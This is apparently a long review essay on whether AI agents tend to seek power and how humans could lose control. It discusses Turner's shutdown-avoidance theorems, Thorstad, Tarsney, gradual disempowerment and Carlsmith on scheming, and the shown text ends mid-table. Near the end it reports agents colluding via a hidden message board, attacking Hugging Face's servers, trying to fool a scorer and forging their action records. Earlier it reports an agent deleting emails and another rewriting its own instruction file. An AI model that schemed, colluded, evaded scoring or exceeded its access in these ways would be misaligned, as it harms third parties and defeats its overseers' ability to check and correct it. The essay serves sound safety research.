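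Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this that doesn't require rewards to be random. For any reward function, they consider every way of swapping which state gets which reward. If the agent can reach several states in which it could stay forever, then for any one of them, at least as many swaps make it better to end up elsewhere as make it better to end up there. Shutdown is usually such a state, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If the game's rules stay fixed and the score function varies, most score functions make it better not to die immediately.

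A related result holds at every discount rate, but it requires a stricter symmetry in the environment: the options after one action must contain a copy of the options after the other. It also allows ties, where both actions are equally likely to be optimal, and with heavy discounting there may be only ties. If γ is 0, the agent in the example compares only the off state with the first part of the corridor, so the rooms don't affect its choice and its chance of staying on is 50%.

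At other discount rates γ, the chance that staying on is better depends on the length of the corridor. If rewards are random and the corridor has *k* states before the rooms, that chance is 1/2 + γ^*k*/4.

| Discount rate γ | Rooms after 1 corridor state | Rooms after 10 corridor states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.02% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |

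The goal of the agent in the second row is to get reward at every step forever, so it has no stopping point. But the agent has almost no preference about shutdown when its extra options are ten steps away. In this model, the tendency to stay on comes from how far ahead the agent cares about reward, which is part of what Ngo and colleagues mean by scope.

The coffee example shows the same limit. If the agent has already delivered the coffee and wants nothing else, all four final states have the same reward, so swapping rewards between them favours neither staying on nor shutting down. The theorem still holds, but the result is a tie, which gives no reason to expect the agent to resist shutdown. Random rewards almost never produce this case because four random numbers are almost never equal.

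The theorem also doesn't measure how much power an agent would seek. The 75% is a share of rankings, and a ranking in which staying on is barely better counts the same as one in which it is much better. Staying on also isn't the same as taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it, and they say nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking agents would disempower others. They also note that their results cover optimal agents in finite environments, while real agents are rarely optimal. Designers, they add, usually try to specify a good reward instead of picking one at random.

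### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful and objects to what others infer from this. He separates three claims:

- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
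- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The first claim is about goals and the second is about agents, which can have many goals. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The third claim is about degree. Most people want to be paid, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because most people find it unappealing. Carlsmith's premises 5 and 6 require the third claim, but the usual arguments support only the first.

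Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly compare AI systems with nation-states, which may seek power but stop short of destroying all their competitors because they also care a little about people elsewhere. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the standard scenarios involve an agent with one overriding goal, and argues that having many values helps an intelligence stay adaptive and balanced.

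Two replies weaken the comparison with people. Carlsmith points out that most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Some human restraint may therefore exist because power is hard to get, and it would be easier for a much more capable agent to get. Ngo and colleagues argue that a second goal may be a poor restraint on an agent that is good at finding strategies. If an agent wants both money and honesty, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, it will probably find ways to make money that it counts as honest and we don't. Thorstad's bank example works because his scruples apply to bank robbery, but no equally good example shows that they would apply to every plan a superhuman strategist could think of.

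Thorstad then asks how misaligned an agent would have to be before it is dangerous. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody should fear it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

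Rapid swamping sounds like a description of unbounded goals, but it differs from them in two ways. Suppose an agent gains *v* from each coat it sells, counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of *D*, and could sell *n* more coats by taking over. Ignoring the risk of failure, taking over is better by its own lights when

*v* × *n* > *D*

If *v* is 1 and *D* is a billion, the agent needs to gain more than a billion extra coats before it would take over. For an agent with no upper limit on coats, some number is always large enough, but that number might exceed what anyone could make. If there are only enough materials for 100 million coats, the agent leaves humanity alone, although its goal is unbounded. A limited goal can also swamp *D*. If *D* were only 50, an agent that stops caring after 500 coats would take over to sell the last 100, which would also be catastrophic underweighting.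 An unbounded goal therefore makes swamping more likely as an agent becomes more capable, because *n* can keep growing, but swamping also depends on what else the agent cares about and what is physically possible.

Thorstad doubts that developers will produce such agents. Many of the usual examples of misalignment come from simple systems, and language models understand human morality fairly well. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours for its research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does with real tools. Carlsmith had also already expected capable systems to understand what people want. He thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. That depends on training, and examples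 from today's models can't settle whether much more capable ones would do so.

Thorstad has three more objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that avoiding shutdown helps to explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but gives little reason to think that any agent would try. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want that ability in order to save whales.

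Another objection concerns how final states are counted. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that an agent can't leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has five rooms in the corridor example, five of the eight final states are in Dreamland, so the agent goes there in 62.5% of rankings. If that prediction is right, designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. But if it's wrong because an agent would treat five ways of counting sheep as more or less the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

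The second answer seems better. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't care which sheep it counted, so the five rooms are a single option to it. The three rooms at the end of the corridor likewise count as three options only for an agent that cares about the differences between them. The 75% figure therefore applies to agents that care about every such difference, and an agent with a narrow goal cares about very few.

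The last objection is that swapping rewards tells us little about a particular agent. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each crime added to his options increases the share of possible swaps that favour some crime over helping. But the extra options don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling them. This shows that the theorem alone can't predict what trained agents do, but not that training will give agents good values, which premise 3 denies.

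### What holds for random goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends instrumental convergence in a more general setting than Turner and colleagues do, though not the whole argument for catastrophe. His agents face a decision tree, a branching sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences and almost never scores all outcomes equally.

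Tarsney's model has finitely many outcomes, so utilities can't grow without limit, and he scales them to lie between 0 and 1. His results therefore hold for agents with bounded utility, which confirms that convergence doesn't require an unbounded goal.

He treats having more power as having access to a wider range of lotteries, and he tests four versions of this idea.

| The more powerful position offers | Does a random agent choose it? |
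|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Every lottery that the other offers, with room to improve on each one in any direction | Almost certainly |
| The first, after swapping some outcomes for others | At least half the time, and sometimes exactly half |
| The second, after swapping some outcomes for others | More than half the time |

Tarsney argues that survival fits the first row, because an agent that stays alive can usually still bring about the same result as its death by doing nothing. Information fits too, because the agent can always ignore it. More money or computing power comes close to fitting the second row, since it helps with almost anything, though he admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

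He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that assigns 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't predict which position an agent would take without knowing what it wants.

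Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires and finds weaker tendencies. Rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open. Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among these tendencies. According to Tarsney, Gallow also objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without any costs, it is useful by definition and the thesis becomes uninteresting. Even the tendency to preserve desires is open to challenge, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

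Tarsney and Gallow disagree less about the mathematics than about how much it matters. Tarsney's strongest result requires the more powerful position to keep every lottery that the weaker one offered, a condition he says real choices rarely if ever meet. Taking over the world would close off some possibilities, such as a quiet life. Thorstad reports Gallow's example that disempowering people would leave an agent with fewer other agents to interact with. Taking over can therefore conflict with keeping options open, which is a good reason to prefer Gallow's cautious conclusion for ordinary choices.

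The gap narrows as the power available approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better than having absolute power, and one with poor prospects otherwise might accept large risks to get it. If nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous, he thinks instrumental convergence may tell us little about what agents will do. He also leaves open how likely an agent is to give up a lot for power, what happens if it dislikes seeking power, and when one agent's power reduces another's. It doesn't always do so, since friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over it if they would all accept any topping one of them suggested.

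Tarsney models random goals as utility functions that score every possible outcome, so a random agent usually cares how the whole future turns out. An agent that wanted only one coffee would give the same score to every future in which the coffee arrived, so control over the rest of the world wouldn't raise its score. His theorems are good evidence that power is useful to agents that care about many things over a long time. Whether real agents will care about so much depends on how people train and use them.

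## Can vague tasks or self-set goals lead to loss of control?

Tarsney's random agents care how the whole future turns out, but some arguments about loss of control start from more ordinary problems. People might state an objective badly, hand over work until they no longer direct it, or build a system that keeps producing things they didn't expect. At first, none of these seems to require a goal without a stopping point.

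### A badly stated objective

Misspecification means that the objective people state, or the reward they use in training, differs from what they want. It is easy to confuse with vagueness, but an underspecified instruction leaves the criterion open, while a misspecified one supplies the wrong criterion, sometimes very precisely. Thorstad mentions an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. The reward was precise and anyone could have checked it, but the agent learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering.

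In Stuart Russell's best-known example, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

The goal of this request is clear, because doctors can tell whether a cure works and finding one finishes the job. The request is underspecified only because it leaves out a rule that nobody thought to state. The trouble comes from "as quickly as possible". Until the cure arrives, more effort could always bring it sooner, so the system has the same reason to keep increasing its effort as an agent told to sell as many coats as it can by Sunday. The example therefore relies on a maximising instruction as well as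 a missing rule.

One death every 3.5 seconds is about nine million a year, so if the tumour trials brought the cure forward by five years, they would save about 45 million people. But if the tumours killed more than about 0.6% of the world's eight billion people before the cure was ready, the trials would kill more people than they saved. An agent that cared about saving lives, the reason for the request, would therefore have good grounds to reject the plan, while one that cared only about speed would not.

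The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reply that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad agrees, arguing that misspecification is most dramatic when engineers have to write a goal as a simple formula, and that we can't assume a superintelligent system would need to receive its goals that way. He illustrates this with GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours.

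This is a good reply about requests made in words, but experiments on unclear instructions limit how far it applies. In *AM-Bench*, agents seldom followed rules that the researchers had deleted from the request, though a ban on giving people cancer is far easier to guess than those rules. An agent that understands the purpose of a request may still miss some of the limits its user had in mind.

A deeper objection is that a system can understand an intention without acting on it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could understand how trivial its task is and carry on anyway. This follows from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's goals and its ability to pursue them can vary independently. People are a partial example. They know that sexual desire evolved because it led to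 children, but they use contraception anyway. Similarly, a system could explain what its designers meant to reward and still pursue what the reward actually reinforced.

The two sides are discussing different stages. Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Thorstad describe what a trained model does with an instruction, while the objection, like Carlsmith's, is about what training made the model want. Training could give a future system the wrong goals if it spent months earning rewards for work that people couldn't check properly.

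The disaster in Russell's example requires both an omission in the request and a search thorough enough to exploit it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best tenth of the plans a human researcher might propose would almost never choose giving many people tumours, because human researchers almost never propose it. A maximiser would choose that plan if it were the fastest, unless its objective counted every harm correctly. People can fix only the omissions they think of, while a milder search gives some protection against the others, so reducing the intensity of the search seems the better approach.

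Even then, a terrible plan isn't yet a loss of control. People would try to switch the system off as soon as they noticed the tumours. Misspecification can explain why the system's aims conflict with ours, but we need the power-seeking argument to judge whether it would resist being switched off.

### Losing control by delegating

Control could also weaken even if every system does roughly what its user asked. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. The passenger names a destination and the car decides the rest. They note that people still set most AI agents' end goals and leave only the subgoals and plans to the agents. But even this freedom reduces human control, and agents get more of it as requests get broader. A shop's agent told to "order 50 coats from the usual supplier"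 has little to decide, while one told to "keep us well stocked" can choose the suppliers, quantities and terms.

The agent can check with the owner, but she may approve its requests without examining them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference" in which people accept decisions without looking at them closely. It also warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit, and end up with nominal authority over results they have little connection to. If the shop's agent sends 60 requests a day, reviewing each for two minutes would take the owner two hours, and approving each after five seconds would leave almost nothing checked.

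There is a little evidence that using AI leads people to defer to it. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey in which people who used AI daily reported the strongest signs of dependence, including deferring to its output and finding it hard to do tasks alone. These are self-reports, and they can't show whether using AI made people defer or whether people who defer use it more.

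Uuk and colleagues call the larger version of this "passive" loss of control. People delegate important decisions because of competition or trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The fullest recent statement comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

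1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.
3. If AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.
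4. AI may also pursue the harmful outcomes that these systems already reward, and do so more effectively than people did.
5. Failures spread. Companies that gain from replacing people can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have stopped them.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive.

Competition drives the process even if nobody wants the result. A company that insists on strict human oversight would be slower than rivals that don't, and might go out of business.

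The argument of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't strictly require any of the three senses of "open-ended", and vague tasks matter less to it than the idea of "handing over the details" suggests. Suppose that every company gives its AI agents exact, limited jobs, such as cutting delivery costs by 5% this quarter, and that the agents do them perfectly. Human workers would still lose their jobs and the influence that came with them, so steps 2 and 3 would still follow. Vague delegation adds a separate problem because people stop knowing how the work gets done.

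Loss of control requires that people can't take back what they delegated. Under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people don't have to supervise every action, but they need a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. If the shop's owner can dismiss her agent after five years and order the coats herself, she has delegated without losing control. But her right to dismiss it is of little use if only the agent knows the suppliers and no one else can run the shop.

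Critics doubt that the process would go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that people would still own most capital when wages disappeared, and could tax AI income. Even if AI systems earned 90% of all income, a 60% tax on their share would leave people with 64% of the total. The notes also question why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they had disempowered themselves, if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. The notes guess that, if we knew how to align AI, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

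The tax calculation assumes that the state still wants to tax AI for people's benefit, which Kulveit and colleagues question. The point about a small elite is harder to answer. It also affects what "loss of control" means, because control is relative, as Chin and colleagues put it, so one group can have it while another has lost it. If forty people directed all the AI systems, it would be a disaster for almost everyone else, but AI would still be under human control.

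*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for us, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that slow problems leave time to respond. The second objection is the usual reason for worrying less about gradual risks, but it is weaker if people gradually lose the ability to respond.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a sociologist's version of the objection. In the gradual scenarios, he says, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But history has plenty of protest, reversal and conflict. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might lose, but say much less about how it might win. Even so, Jedlička thinks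 the reaction to approaching AI could itself cause the greatest disruption.

The critical notes end with the best case for the other side, a coherent scenario in which every step is conjecture. About twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and the most profitable systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People get used to AI spending some resources on its own preferences, and adopt beliefs that justify this. Those who object deploy less AI, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. In this scenario, goals that no person assigned cause harm because people tolerate them.

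### Systems that are meant to surprise us

Research on open-endedness describes a different way novelty could lead to danger. Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and often have no well-defined objective that people could adjust. People would struggle to guide such a system even if they understood what it had made so far.

Ecoffet and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that the search process follows, and the incentives of the agents it produces. Ordinary training tries to make the explicit incentives match the ideal objective. An open-ended process may reward only survival or novelty, in the hope that something useful appears, so the designer's role is more like regulating an economy than making a product. The agents may then develop incentives that differ from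 both, as people want sugar in amounts that no longer help them survive.

Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether anyone can steer an open-ended process. Breeders made foxes tame within about 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an undirected process afterwards. But when Australians released cane toads to control a pest, the toads damaged the local ecology and left the pest alone. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended system for a while, then continuing copies of it with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. They don't claim to know whether creativity and control are compatible.

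The most developed recent version comes from Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They argue that a safety check at one time may not hold later. Let R_*t*(A) be the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from an output A, and let ε be the most harm they would accept. Certification fails, on their definition, if there are times *t* < *t′* < *t\** such that

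R_*t*(A_*t′*) ≤ ε and R_*t*(A_*t\**) > ε

The formula doesn't quite match the case that Sheth and colleagues describe in words. Both of its estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so the observer already expects the later output to be dangerous. In the case they describe, the observer would expect the later output to be safe and be wrong. That failure is more worrying because no one would know to stop.

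Neither version follows from novelty alone. The running tally of coin tosses can count as open-ended, and it is harmless. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts who had studied its earlier ones. But AlphaGo could only place stones on a board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes the general point that a chess program may be unpredictable on the board and entirely predictable outside it. Stix and colleagues quote a proposed US law with one of the broadest definitions of loss of control, and even that definition counts unpredictable behaviour only when it is harmful to humanity.

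If we know a clever agent's goal, we can often predict where it will end up better than how it will get there. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong entry, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves but knew it would try to win. This kind of prediction works less well for an open-ended system, which may not have a fixed goal. Limits on what the system can access are more reliable because they don't depend on knowing its goal, but they get harder to maintain as people connect agents to email, money and code.

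The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues also contains a partial safeguard. It requires the system's products to remain learnable, so a system that people could no longer understand would stop being open-ended for them. But people need only be able to make sense of each surprise with enough study, and while that delay is acceptable for a Go strategy, they may understand a new pathogen too late.

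Sheth and colleagues support their case with incidents involving OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. In one, a user had told an agent to confirm before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed it and dropped that instruction. The agent started deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

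These are second-hand reports, and Sheth and colleagues present them as early signs because fully open-ended systems aren't yet widely deployed. In the email case, an agent lost a limit and carried on with its job, which has little to do with novelty. Stix and colleagues would probably call this a pure malfunction, meaning a failure that doesn't come from the system's goals. The other case fits the argument better, because checking the agent on its first day would have given its user little idea of how it would behave two weeks later.

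### How one sense can become another

The email incident suggests a more general worry that a task might be harmless when a person assigns it but change as the agent works. Only some of these changes have evidence behind them.

| Change | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fills a gap in a vague request with its own criterion | Documented | Research agents with incomplete questions often guessed, and many didn't mention it |
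| The criterion it picks is "as much as possible" | Conjecture | Those experiments didn't record whether the agent's criterion had a limit |
| An agent loses a limit that a person set | Reported | The deleted emails |
| Behaviour that seemed limited in training has no limit elsewhere | Documented in simple systems | The tree-cutting agent described below |
| An agent without a task invents one | Documented, when its prompt tells it to | The agent that wrote calculators and leap year checkers |
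| The goal it invents has no stopping point | Conjecture | That agent's goals were all small and finite |
| An agent changes its own standing instructions | Reported | The nightly job |

The second row, where "nicer" becomes "more clicks", is the step that would connect everyday vague requests to the arguments about unbounded goals. But an agent can choose a measure without maximising it. It might use clicks to choose between three front pages and then stop. To find out whether an agent was maximising clicks, researchers would have to let it continue after it had a good page.

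The nearest thing to a documented case is the tree-cutting agent Thorstad describes, which trained in places with many trees and learned to cut them down as fast as it could. In other places, it destroyed the forest. The trees had never run out during training, so nothing there had shown that its strategy had no stopping point. Thorstad answers that broad training reduces such errors. That is reasonable for forests, but less reassuring for situations that no training covers, such as having far more money or access than before.

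Even rare misreadings could matter if agents handle enough requests. If an agent reads one vague request in 500 as an order to maximise something, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 such requests is about 86%. Most of these cases would end harmlessly because the task has a deadline or the owner notices. A case would be dangerous only if it combined a lasting goal, a large gain from more power and enough access to get that power. The 86% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

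The same conditions apply to a self-set goal. If the shop's agent decides to collect as many newsletter subscribers as possible, the goal is no more dangerous than if the owner had assigned it. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that departing from one's original incentives can be good, since much of what people value, such as art and justice, came from pursuing more than survival and reproduction. The difference is that the owner may not have seen the goal before work begins. If she asks for endless subscribers herself, she has a chance to notice that the request has no limit, but when the agent picks the goal, she has that chance only if it shows her its plans and she reads them.

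## Can a clear and limited task lead to loss of control?

The task "translate these ten pages into Spanish" could go badly even though the shop's owner chose it herself, anyone can check the result, and it ends. She might notice that "as many subscribers as possible" has no limit, but she would find nothing wrong with the translation task. Training on jobs like this might have left the agent with a goal that extends far beyond them. Or the agent might want only the ten translated pages and do harm to get them.

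### How far ahead training looks

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines the first possibility by asking whether an advanced AI might do well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer needs a goal that extends past the period that training rewards, so Carlsmith first defines that period. His "incentivised episode" is the stretch of time after an action over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring the consequences. If developers train a model from 1 January to 1 July, its episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after that can affect the training. If each update depends only on the ten minutes after an action, the episode is ten minutes.

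People often use "episode" for any natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, but Carlsmith warns that training may actually reward results over a different period. In his example, an agent must choose each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Over ten days, always taking earns 10 points in total and always giving earns 90. But taking earns one point more on any single day, so if the episode really is one day, training should teach the agent to take.

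Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) that tested this. Policy gradients, a common training method, did teach agents to take. With another method, Q-learning, three of five agents learned to take, but the other two learned to give almost 90% of the time, although the method was supposed to ignore rewards on later days. So developers can't determine how far ahead a model learns to look just by deciding what to call an episode.

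### Ten minutes of gold coins

Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal "get as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes", or it might learn "get as many coins as possible over all time". In an ordinary run, both goals lead it to pick up every coin within reach and so earn the same reward. Nothing that happens after ten minutes affects the updates, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to adopt the longer goal, but it doesn't push the model away from that goal either.

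A model that wants coins only within its ten-minute episode and one that wants coins over all time behave differently only when they can trade coins now for coins later. Suppose a model can either collect 30 coins or spend the ten minutes building a machine that will produce a thousand coins tomorrow. A model with the longer goal builds the machine, ends the episode with nothing, and is penalised in training. Developers can create such choices on purpose, and Carlsmith sees this as a good reason for optimism, as long as the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A model that does understand, and wants coins over all time, might collect the 30 coins, just as a harmless model would, so that training doesn't change its goal, and then build the machine after it is deployed.

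### Why the longer goal might win

Carlsmith expects longer-term goals mainly because goals don't come with time limits. A model that gets five minutes for each maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop wanting that when the time is up. Ngo and colleagues give similar reasons to expect broadly scoped goals, based on simplicity and generalisation. A limit is an extra condition that a model has to represent, so if training favours simple solutions, it will tend to favour goals without one. A system that carries its skills into unfamiliar situations will probably carry its goals there too, even when it has far more time or power than it had in training.

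The simplicity argument is stronger for some goals than for others. Carlsmith mentions a model that cares whether its answer is honest. That goal needs no time limit because it concerns only the answer, not what happens afterwards. "Translate this page faithfully" is the same kind of goal, whereas "keep Spanish customers well informed" is about the state of the world and could occupy an agent for years. Carlsmith thinks schemers' goals probably can be simpler in some sense, but he gives this little weight. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plans, and he guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

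Carlsmith considers other ways a long-term goal could arise. A model might start with a mix of impulses that favour coins, reflect on what it "really" wants, and settle on coins for all time. Some people came to care about the very distant future through this kind of reflection, although evolution never rewarded them for it. But he is sceptical of the comparison, since many reflective people still choose short-term goals. He worries that AI safety researchers, who often care about the far future themselves, may assume that any rational agent would too.

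Training might also lengthen a goal more actively. If a model already understands that it is in training, and has a short-term goal that earns mediocre rewards, a longer-term goal would give it a reason to do what training rewards and so score better. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to a man's brain could turn him from mostly wanting to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future. He doesn't rule out a similar change in AI, because small steps can sometimes have surprising effects in systems with so many adjustable parts.

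His rough overall estimate is a chance of about 25% that a model somewhat better than humans would do well in training in substantial part to gain power for itself or other AIs later. This assumes that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has had standard training on long real-world tasks. He thinks shorter tasks would reduce the risk. Training on month-long episodes still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about what happens after the month, but it gives the model more practice at thinking about distant consequences.

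A goal can outlast its episode and still be bounded. The maths solver's goal is complete once anyone solves the problem, even if that takes a century. Carlsmith argues that resource-hungry goals, such as maximising something over all of space and time, lead to scheming much more reliably than others. So for limited tasks to lead reliably to scheming, training on them would have to give a model a goal that outlasts the episode and that much more power would help it achieve. Evidence that training produces lasting goals isn't evidence that those goals would make much more power useful.

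### Models that want the reward itself

Researchers have since paid more attention to models that want reward for its own sake. Such a model might care only about its score in the current episode, or about the scores of every copy of itself, now and later. A model that cares about every copy's scores is close to a schemer. One that cares only about the current episode should be easier to control, because it gains nothing from helping other copies or from hiding its habits so that people will deploy it.

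The two goals have the same target and differ only in what the model counts as itself, so a small change in training might turn one into the other. Much training text refers to an AI model as one individual with one name, which may encourage the wider goal. Training can push the other way when episodes affect each other. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and a second episode then rewards it for honestly reporting what it did. If it cares only about the second episode, it confesses. If it cares about all its copies, it may give up that reward and keep quiet so that developers don't fix the loophole. Training would then either narrow its goal or teach it to confess for the time being.

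A model that cares only about the current episode isn't completely safe either. Carlsmith points out that if an episode lasted a month, a model that wanted only its reward would have a reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process, provided the attempt increased its reward within the month.

### Whether hard problems require long-term goals

If short tasks are safer, developers could give AI systems only short tasks. In a 2024 report, MIRI argued that this would give up much of what people want from advanced AI, because hard scientific research requires systems that pursue outcomes persistently. Researchers run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that stops at each one would make little progress. Finding a cure for one disease is a clear and limited task, but on this view it needs a persistent system as much as an endless task would.

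Carlsmith had already weakened the inference from such tasks to dangerous goals by arguing that a task can need long-term optimisation without needing an AI that has long-term goals. The managers of a fifteen-year drug programme, for example, could ask an AI system for the best next experiment, judge the proposal within a week, and then ask again. The system would only ever be trying to write a good proposal while the managers pursued the fifteen-year goal.

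Given this distinction, developers can avoid giving a model long-term goals, but they might not do so. Carlsmith describes a company that rewards a model now for actions that seem likely to raise the company's long-term profit. The model might learn to want the immediate reward. But if the company judges the model's actions well enough, the best way to earn that reward might be to care about long-term profit. The managers in the drug programme could produce the same result by accident.

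MIRI's claim also concerns persistence, which differs from scope because an agent can be very persistent about one small task. Something like this happened in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to use a known flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that an agent using any approach other than the specified flaw would fail. The task was not open-ended in any of the three senses, because it had a stated test of success, it required only one flag, and people had assigned it.

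Many of the tasks were also impossible, although nobody had intended that. *ExploitGym* estimates that the specified flaw gives no way into about 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, for 198 of the 898 tasks, none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. The agents gained access to the internet, and on 11 July they began breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack, of which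 about 95% were copies of an internal research model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials.

By then, the agents no longer needed to find the flag, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to calculate it without breaking into anything. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool this scorer. At least 7% of the agents in METR's data also forged parts of their own records, though METR found only small tests of the technique.

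OpenAI's version of the test did not include the scorer the agents expected. It checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they had calculated. OpenAI concludes that the agents' other actions did not improve their scores.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. After three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded instead that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer.

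The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
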